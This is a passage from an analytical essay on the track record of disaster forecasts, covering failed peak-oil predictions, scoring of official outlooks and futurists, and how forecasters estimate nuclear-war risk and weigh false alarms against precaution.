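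He still thought that he and his colleagues had only "slightly over-stretched" on timing or confidence. He wrote that the plateau in output might last a little longer, but certainly not until 2030. Production instead rose from 85.1 million barrels a day in 2005 to 88.5 million in 2011 and 97.9 million in the third quarter of 2015, according to official figures for all liquid fuels in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)*. If only the timing had been wrong, the decline should have got closer, but it moved further away for at least four years after his review.

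He also suggested that without the 2008 financial crisis, output might have peaked slightly higher and begun to decline by 2011, though he called this a weak caveat. It is weaker than he thought, because if the recession left 3 million barrels a day in the ground for two years, it saved only 2.2 billion barrels, or about 25 days of world consumption. On the peak-oil theory, that would delay the peak by weeks.

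The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes hedged his forecast less. After announcing that oil production had peaked in December 2005, he wrote that the world would be "back in the Stone Age" by 2025 and that his career as a prophet was over.

The claim that a failed forecast was still useful is harder to test, because it depends on what people did with the forecast. Bardi makes this claim about Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 forecast, but he also says that decision-makers ignored it, that members of the peak-oil movement mostly failed to produce political proposals, and that some stocked food, guns and ammunition. On his account, the warning could have been useful but mostly wasn't. The forecast would have helped an airline that locked in fuel prices in 1998 and hurt an investor who bought oil in early 2014, a few months before the price collapsed.

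The journalist Kurt Cobb makes the best case for erring on the side of alarm in Resilience's *Previous long-term government, industry oil forecasts badly overestimated supply* (2012). He argues that most people benefit from unexpectedly low prices when forecasters predict too little oil, but the world is unprepared for a shortage when they predict too much. This is a good reason to prepare for an unlikely shortage, but not to call it likely. If preparations cost $100 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss in a shortage, they are worth making when the chance of a shortage is above 10%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% can say so and still recommend them.

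### Official forecasts that were too reassuring

Cobb's main complaint is that official forecasters had been badly wrong in the opposite direction. He compared three outlooks from 2000 with what happened in 2010. One came from the National Intelligence Council, which advises the head of American intelligence.

| Source | World liquid fuels in 2010, million barrels a day | Oil price in 2010, adjusted for inflation |
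|---|---|---|
| EIA | 93.2 | About $28 |
| IEA | 95.8 | About $28 |
| National Intelligence Council | About 92 (implied) | No substantial rise |
| Actual | 87.1 | $79.61 |

The supply forecasts were 6% to 10% too high, but the actual price was almost three times what the two agencies projected. Output was 6.5% below the EIA's figure, and at a constant short-run elasticity of 0.15, a shortfall that size would raise the price only from $28 to about $44. Buyers must also have wanted more oil at any given price than the EIA expected, which fits Cobb's point that all three organizations underestimated demand in Asia.

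The IEA also greatly overestimated Saudi Arabia's future oil production. Its 2004 outlook projected that the country would eventually produce 22.5 million barrels a day. By 2012 the agency's scenario for 2030 was 11.4 million, according to Resilience's *An analysis of World Energy Outlook 2012*. Peak-oil writers had correctly called the earlier figure unrealistic.

Fabius Maximus draws the opposite lesson from a later outlook, the IEA's 2008 forecast of 96 million barrels a day of liquid fuels for 2015. The forecast was within about 2% of the third-quarter figure, and he concludes that people should have listened to the major agencies. But he concedes that the match was partly accidental, because the IEA had not foreseen the recession. The IEA had also assumed that oil would average $100 a barrel in 2007 dollars from 2008 to 2015, and by early 2016 the price was about $30. *The Peak of the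 Oil Age*, by critics of the 2008 outlook, forecast a world oil supply of only 75 million barrels a day in 2030. For that to come true, output would have to fall by about a quarter in the next four years.

Anyone can make the agencies look foolish or wise by choosing the outlook of 2000 or that of 2008, so the better test is to check them all. Wachtmeister, Henke and Höök (2018), in *Oil projections in retrospect*, did this for the IEA's outlooks from 2000 to 2016. They measured the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, as a percentage of the outcome:

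| Five-year projection | Average error |
|---|---|
| World oil supply | 4% |
| Conventional oil outside OPEC | 4.8% |
| OPEC oil | 8.9% |
| Unconventional oil | 37% |
| Oil price | 37% |

The IEA's projections for the world total were more accurate than those for its parts because the errors in the parts offset each other. The agency repeatedly had to lower its projections for OPEC and, in later years, raise those for unconventional oil, especially American shale. A reader who checked only the total would have overestimated how well the agency understood the oil market.

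Forecasters can also use past errors to decide how wide a range to put around a new projection. In 2017 Lynn Kaack and colleagues tested this on the EIA's annual outlooks for the United States. They measured how far off earlier projections were for each number of years ahead, then used the spread of those errors as the range for later projections. For most quantities, these ranges worked better than the EIA's own high and low scenarios.

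If past five-year price projections typically missed by a factor of 1.65 in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of the price), a new projection of $80 would have a 95% range of about $30 to $213. This range is based on the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones, so a war or a new drilling technique could still take the price outside it. But readers could see from the range that $80 is a rough guess.

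The EIA presents its projections as scenarios and publishes comparisons of old projections with outcomes. But users often need a forecast and treat the central scenario as one. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who as a young wartime statistician found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

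### Attempts to score futurists

In 1967 Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to computing's long, steady trends in cost and performance. Such trends also made battery costs comparatively predictable.

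On his blog Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky used a research group's scores for predictions by three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right roughly half the time, and Robert Heinlein far less often. Karnofsky thought the overall record was fine, but acknowledged that there was no clear benchmark for "fine" and that others might read the same predictions differently.

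In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the accuracy of forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, choosing those whose predictions were old enough to check. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others had made predictions that were too vague to score or had set dates too far ahead.

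Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades it. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and got 7%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so at least one of them was applying a very unusual standard. Luu explains some of his grades. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

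Luu explains the failures much as Tetlock does. The poor forecasters applied a few big ideas to everything, such as endless exponential growth or coming environmental doom, and rarely examined their past errors. The accurate ones knew their subjects in depth. But Luu chose the accurate group from memory, after their predictions had come true, so he may have missed people who knew just as much and were wrong.

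These percentages don't measure skill by themselves, because some predictions are much easier than others. Luu gives Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for betting against other people's unlikely claims. Someone who predicted every January since 1946 that nobody would use a nuclear weapon in war that year would also have a perfect record. Tetlock accounted for difficulty by comparing forecasters with mechanical rules scored on the same questions, which neither Luu nor Karnofsky did.

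In a 2019 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead was too poor in quality to show how well people can forecast over such periods. Most of the forecasts were imprecise, lacked probabilities, or came from people who weren't trying very hard to be accurate. His conclusion fits the evidence better than Karnofsky's or Luu's.

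### What lists of failed forecasts leave out

Websites and books often list failed predictions of doom as evidence that nobody should believe the next one. The quotations may be genuine, but the compiler chose them because the predictions failed. Suppose careful forecasters give each of 100 possible disasters a 20% chance, and are perfectly calibrated. Twenty of the disasters happen and 80 don't. A compiler who quotes only the warnings about those 80, without their probabilities, can make excellent forecasters look ridiculous.

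Hedged forecasts rarely appear on such lists. Hallock and colleagues wanted the range of their scenarios to include the actual path of production, but a predicted peak between 2004 and 2053 is not very newsworthy. A range that wide is also hard to refute, so omitting it leaves out a cautious but not very informative forecast.

The list in Fabius Maximus is fairer than most because it includes forecasters who expected no early peak. Robert Hirsch, the lead author of the 2005 report on oil shortages, collected its 22 entries from forecasts made between 2003 and 2008. Sixteen gave a date of 2015 or earlier. Fabius Maximus notes that most of the forecasters had expressed uncertainty about their dates, but the list shows only the years, some with a plus sign, such as "2020+" for two consulting firms and "2030+" for the EIA and IEA. Predicting a peak no earlier than 2030 is much safer than predicting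 one in 2010, because the forecast is right if the peak comes in 2030 or any later year.

Failed reassurances are harder to collect, partly because many forecasters fail by leaving something out. Gardner and Tetlock found that The Economist's preview of 2011 gave no hint of the Arab revolutions, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden. It contained no sentence embarrassing enough to quote, but it left readers unprepared for the biggest events of the first half of the year. Some reassurances were explicit. When oil cost about $11 a barrel, one writer quoted by Cobb called its supply "basically unlimited" for practical purposes, and ten years later the price reached a record.

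A fair sample has to include every forecast from a source chosen in advance, whether or not the forecast came true. Tetlock's study and the review of the IEA's outlooks both used samples of this kind. Nobody has collected such a sample of collapse forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s, so the share that failed is unknown.

### Why boldness pays

Famous experts in Tetlock's study were slightly less accurate than obscure ones. He thinks the news media are part of the reason, because an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than one who weighs the sources of instability against the forces holding the country together and concludes that little will probably change. The correlation between fame and inaccuracy was mild, though, and doesn't establish whether fame makes experts bolder or boldness makes them famous.

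Forecasters can also gain a reputation through luck. If 1,000 pundits each make three bold predictions that have a 10% chance of coming true, on average one of them will get all three right by chance. Journalists will remember that pundit and forget most of the other 999. The pundit may then sincerely believe that the method works and apply it to the next subject.

Tschoegl and Armstrong defend the demand for bold forecasts. During six years as an economist in Tokyo, Tschoegl noticed that his fund-manager clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of opinion as well as the average. The clients wanted some forecasters who sincerely held extreme views, and ignored anyone who said an outcome was unlikely but worth considering. He and Armstrong suggest consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and using the average and spread of their forecasts.

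This is sensible advice for a fund manager who hears many forecasts a month, but less useful to a newspaper reader who sees only the pessimistic ones. Forecasters may also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. The EIA and IEA price projections made in 2000 for 2010 were only 25 cents apart, and both were more than $50 too low.

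## How forecasters now estimate rare disasters

Few of the people who predicted nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s showed how they had reached their conclusions. Forecasters today often split a question about the risk of war into smaller ones, answer each with a number and publish the arithmetic, so critics can see which number to dispute. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight people with strong forecasting records used this method to decide whether it was safe to stay in London. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that included five of them, published their calculations.

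### A London forecast, step by step

The forecasters first defined the event as an informed resident dying from a nuclear explosion in London within a month, allowing for people who would leave as the danger grew. The definition matters because similar-sounding events can have very different probabilities. In the same month, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), from the online prediction platform Metaculus, reported the forecasts of 13 top performers on the platform. Their median forecast was 2% for a Russian nuclear weapon killing anyone outside Russia by the end of the year, and 0.35% for a full-scale war in which Russia and the United States each launched at least 100 warheads.

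Forecasters next choose a base rate. Russia and NATO have never fought a nuclear war, so a simple count gives a chance of zero, which hardly anyone believes. Forecasters commonly use Laplace's rule of succession instead, which adds one imaginary year with the event and one without. After *n* years without the event, it gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year. Nuño Sempere, one of the eight, counted from 1953 and got 1/71, or 1.4% a year, which he halved because he thought the rule tends to overestimate.

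The Metaculus forecasters also counted two serious false alarms in fifty years, the Petrov incident of 1983 and a 1995 scare over a Norwegian rocket, which is a rate of 4% a year. To turn that rate into a risk of war, a forecaster has to guess how often such an alarm leads to a launch. A guess of one in 100 gives a risk of 0.04% a year, and one in 10 gives 0.4%.

Samotsvety then split the path to a death in London into four stages:

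| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war within the month | 0.067% |
| A nuclear weapon hits central London, if there is such a war | 18% |
| An informed resident fails to leave in time, if one does | 25% |
| That person dies | 78% |

Multiplying the four numbers gives about 24 in a million. Forecasters estimate each probability as if the earlier stages had happened. A forecaster who forgets this will get far too low an answer, because a strike on London is much more likely during a nuclear war than in an ordinary month.

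Splitting the question also shows where people disagree. A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast put the risk about ten times higher. He doubted that residents would get out in time. He also objected that an 18% chance of a strike on London assumes leaders can probably control a nuclear war once it starts, an assumption strategists have debated for decades.

Forecasts for short and long periods should also agree. A risk of 0.067% a month would compound to 0.8% a year if it stayed constant, but the group expected the crisis to ease. Someone who gave 1% for the coming month and 2% for the coming decade would be saying that about half the decade's risk fell in the first month. Passing this check doesn't make a forecast accurate. In 2005, 79 security experts gave median probabilities of 10% for a nuclear attack within five years and 20% within ten. These are consistent, since both imply about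 2% a year, but no attack occurred.

Finally, the group combined its eight answers using the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so forecasts of 1% and 10% are odds of 1/99 and 1/9. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives about 1/30, or a probability of 3.2%, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5%. The method keeps one high forecast from dominating, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who thinks the event is practically impossible. Samotsvety therefore left out the highest and lowest answers, which raised the pooled risk almost eightfold, from 3.1 to 24 in a million.

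### Current estimates of nuclear catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, put similar questions to a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The institute recruited 80 experts from various fields and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier contests. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. They had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

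Only about a dozen of those experts specialized in nuclear weapons. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys a month apart.

The table gives median forecasts from both studies. The last two columns turn them into a constant annual hazard.

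| Event | Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts, per year | Superforecasters, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 deaths in one nuclear attack (2022) | 2030 | 4.5% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| At least 10 million deaths (2024) | 2045 | 5% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies (2022) | 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies (2022) | 2100 | 8% | 4% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
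| Fewer than 5,000 people survive (2022) | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.007% | 0.001% |

Within the 2022 tournament, the yearly rates for 2050 and 2100 nearly match, so both groups were consistent over time. The superforecasters' estimates are less consistent across the two studies. Any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people, so a war that kills 10 million must be at least as likely. Yet the superforecasters in 2024 gave it a slightly lower yearly rate than those in 2022 gave the deadlier war. The studies asked different superforecasters two years apart, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the mismatch suggests that estimates this small are rough.

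A sample of the American public gave 10% for the 2045 question, twice the experts' figure.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) summarizes a two-part survey that Alexander Sorg presented at Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2025. The survey's medians for 2045 are also 5% and 1%, and its design matches that of Williams and colleagues, so it appears to use the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Respondents thought a crisis communications network would reduce the risk more than either of two better-known ideas, promising not to use nuclear weapons first or ending the American president's sole authority to launch them.

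Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that in October 2026 a Lancet commission on threats to health relied on the tournament's forecasts, by then four years old, for its estimates of the risk of human extinction.

### Why experts worry more than superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack that kills a thousand people, though only four nuclear experts answered that question. Their estimates differed by a factor of two for the death of a tenth of humanity, and by a factor of seven for near-extinction. This suggests that they disagreed more about what a war would do than about whether one would start. The crucial question is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Nobody has been able to test the models of nuclear winter. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear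 War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, regards both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain.

In 2024 the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of five even for a war that kills 10 million people, so nuclear winter can't be the whole explanation. Bombs on a few large cities could kill that many without any change in the climate. Participants with higher estimates pointed to current conflicts, proliferation and weaker arms control, while those with lower ones emphasized how long deterrence has worked. People who already fear nuclear war may also be more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with deadlines a few months or years away, where a forecast of little change is usually right.

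*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

The tournament's short-term results don't show which group to trust either. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on those questions. Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

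The errors suggest that the experts expected more change in general. This helped them with AI, which advanced quickly. On four measures of AI progress, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, compared with 10% for superforecasters. But they were further off about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, where progress was slow. These machines captured 10,000 tons in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

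### Early indicators and the shortage of outcomes

These forecasters' predictions can't be compared with the outcome until 2100, so researchers look for earlier events that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their long-term estimates.

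Williams and colleagues collected similar information about nuclear war. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. The overall forecast is an average of the two cases, so if *x* is the risk without an invasion,

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × *x* = 5%

which makes *x* about 3.3%. An expert who holds these views should therefore lower the forecast by about a third if 2030 passes without an invasion. Writing down both numbers in advance makes it harder to treat every outcome as a sign of growing danger.

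Such indicators test how well a forecaster understands the events that lead to war, but not whether the forecaster has assigned the right probability to the final step, from invasion to nuclear catastrophe. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

These catastrophes are too rare to show which forecasters are more accurate. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and nuclear experts gave 2%. Nobody used one, which favors the superforecasters by only 0.985 to 0.98, a negligible difference. The same problem affects the 2045 forecasts. If one forecaster puts the annual hazard at 0.25% and another at 0.05%, the world would need about 1,500 years without a catastrophe before the evidence favored the second forecaster by twenty to one.

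### When skilled forecasters differ a millionfold

In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of death from nuclear war in London, but the group reported that their answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 deaths per million. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) put the spread at seven orders of magnitude in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

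Kwong and colleagues wanted to know whether such disagreement was normal. In 2024 they held three one-day workshops on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China, attended by 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts. Participants read four scenarios, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate through five further levels: 100 more deaths, an enemy nuclear alert, enemy nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Their estimates could also allow for a crisis skipping levels.

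For one scenario involving China, participants' estimates of the chance of an attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, all-out war would come after about 11 seconds by one participant's estimates, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Multiplying probabilities accounts for part of the disagreement between participants. Five steps with a 10% chance each have a combined chance of one in 100,000, while five steps at 1% have one in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Participants also disagreed about how a war would develop. In each person's estimates, one route typically accounted for about 70% to 75% of the total probability, but the group's favorites included at least five different routes in every scenario.

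Unlike Williams and colleagues, Kwong and colleagues found no link between people's expertise and how likely they thought escalation was. But the estimates varied so widely that a sample of 36 people was unlikely to reveal a fivefold difference between groups.

Kwong and colleagues argue that the numbers are still useful, because the uncertainty lies in the subject: informed people disagree about how a nuclear crisis would go, and leaders will act on some estimate whether or not anyone writes it down. Kwong and colleagues advise forecasters to publish the range of individual answers and to avoid unnecessary decimal places. This is sound advice for the surveys too, since a reader who sees only a median of 5% can't tell how widely the experts' answers varied.

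The workshops did identify early nuclear alerts as a neglected danger. Participants' estimates implied that if an enemy put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Measures to prevent early alerts might therefore be useful even to people who disagree about what would happen after an alert. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) proposes acting even earlier, by preventing armed crises between nuclear states.

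### What past false alarms imply for a new warning

People who dismiss a new warning often cite earlier ones that failed. How much those failures matter depends on how often disasters happen and how often people warn of them when nothing is coming. Suppose a disaster strikes in 1% of years, and experts give a warning before 90% of disasters but also in 9% of quiet years. In 1,000 years there would be ten disasters, nine of them with a warning, and about 89 false alarms. In general, if *P* is the base rate, *h* the share of disasters that follow a warning and *f* the share of quiet years with one, the chance of disaster after a warning is

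*hP* / (*hP* + *f*(1 − *P*))

which here is 9%. About ten warnings in eleven are false, yet each one raises the risk from 1% to 9%.

If the experts warn every year whatever the evidence, *h* and *f* are both 1 and the formula gives 1%, which is the base rate. Because such warnings contain no information, they are a reason to go back to the base rate, which may be well above zero.

The answer also depends on which past cases a forecaster counts. Imagine someone in late 2025 trying to judge a warning that the world could soon lose a large part of its oil supply:

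| Comparison class | Record before 2026 | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| Famous dated forecasts of a world oil peak | None of seven right about total output | Very low |
| Closures of the Strait of Hormuz | None in 53 years | 1.8% a year, by Laplace's rule |
| Wars and upheavals that cut Middle Eastern exports sharply | Four in 53 years (1973, 1979, 1980, 1990) | 7.5% a year |

The last class implies a better than even chance within ten years, while using the first would have given the listener a reason to ignore the warning. The peak-oil forecasts failed because prices brought new supply, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a war will stop tankers. The third class was the best guide because it shares a cause with the feared event and has enough cases to estimate a rate, although starting in 1973 makes that rate slightly too high.

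Participants in the 2022 tournament had the same difficulty with nuclear war. Most took the base rate of a catastrophe to be zero, because the bombs of 1945 did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some excluded them because they happened during a world war. One team noted that these choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

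Warnings that came true belong beside the failures:

| Subject | Came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Colombia, 1985: geologists had mapped the danger to Armero weeks before mudflows killed about 23,000 people | Guadeloupe, 1976: some 70,000 people left home for months, but no major eruption followed |
| Pandemics | 2019: an international board warned of a fast-spreading respiratory disease months before COVID-19 | 1976: American officials feared a swine flu pandemic that never came |
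| Infrastructure | Texas, 2011: regulators urged protection against cold, and power plants froze in 2021 | 1998–99: forecasters expected long breakdowns from the Year 2000 problem |
| Oil | Analysts had long warned that war could close Hormuz, as it did in 2026 | 1977: the CIA expected demand to exceed capacity by 1985 |
| Nuclear war | None | 1960: C. P. Snow expected explosions within ten years |

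These are chosen cases, so they don't give a success rate, but they show that a failed warning can rest on good evidence. The volcano in Guadeloupe was shaking and venting steam, and American soldiers had caught a new strain of flu.

*Lessons From Peak Oil*, a summary of a blog post, attributes the failure of peak oil forecasts to fixed ideas about reserves and neglect of how people adapt. It suggests that some warnings of an AI catastrophe make similar mistakes, though it counts AI among the risks that deserve serious attention. The oil price rewarded new supply and thrift, and the comparison is useful if it leads people to ask what would have a similar effect in AI. Competition between AI developers might reward safer systems, or it might reward whoever takes more risks, as in an arms race. The failed oil forecasts can't show which is more likely, because that depends on how AI systems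 and the companies that build them behave.

### When an unlikely disaster justifies action

A person deciding whether to prepare doesn't need to think the disaster probable. If protection costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the disaster has probability *p*, then protection saves *pL* on average. It pays when

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a town can spend $2 million on a wall that would prevent $100 million of damage in a flood. The wall is worth building if the chance of a flood during its life is above 2%. If the chance is 5%, the town should build it, even though the wall will probably never hold back any water. Twenty such towns would spend $40 million on walls and save $100 million in damage on average.

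The rule also shows when a disagreement affects the decision. Samotsvety calculated that a 24-in-a-million risk of losing 50 years of life means an average loss of about ten hours, and did not recommend leaving London. For someone who considers a month away as bad as losing 40 hours of life, leaving is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 91 in a million. The pooled forecast was below that threshold and the reviewer's estimate was above it, so a person who accepted the forecast should stay and one who accepted the reviewer's estimate should leave. The millionfold disagreement among most of the eight forecasters made no practical difference, because someone who put the risk at one in ten billion and someone who put it at 60 in a million would both stay.

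The survey by Williams and colleagues allows a similar calculation for governments. By the median expert's estimate, a communications network for crises would cut the danger of such a catastrophe by a quarter, and $500 million of funding would raise the chance that governments set it up from 15% to 25%. The money would therefore lower the 5% risk by

5% × 25% × 10% = 0.125%

With at least 10 million lives at stake, the network would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' lower figures give about 1,200 lives, at roughly $420,000 each. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so either set of numbers easily justifies the spending, even though both groups think there will probably be no catastrophe. The weak point is the network's effect, which is an untested guess. Multiplying medians from separate questions is also a rough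 method.

False alarms can do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu, then stopped after several hundred developed a paralyzing nerve disorder. False alarms can also make people ignore the next warning, and fear of raising one can be deadly. Colombian officials hesitated to evacuate Armero partly because of what it would cost if the volcano did not erupt.

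The rule can include this harm. If a false alarm does additional damage *D*, protection pays only when

*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*L* + *D*)

If the town would lose another $5 million in trust by building the wall when no flood comes, the threshold rises from 2% to 6.7%, and a 5% risk no longer justifies the wall. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, argues in Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* that the standard of success is the harm avoided. Harm avoided is the right measure, but officials can observe the cost of a false alarm much more easily than the harm they prevented.

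When a possible loss is very large, even a tiny probability can seem to justify almost any precaution. In October 2022 Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. According to Kwong and colleagues, American intelligence thought the chance would be 50% if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Fear of escalation helped persuade the United States to withhold long-range weapons from Ukraine. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even if the possibility rose only from 5% to 15%, "nothing is more serious." But that caution harmed Ukrainians, and a government that gives way whenever a rival raises the estimated risk gives the rival a reason to make more threats, which should also be counted against the precaution.
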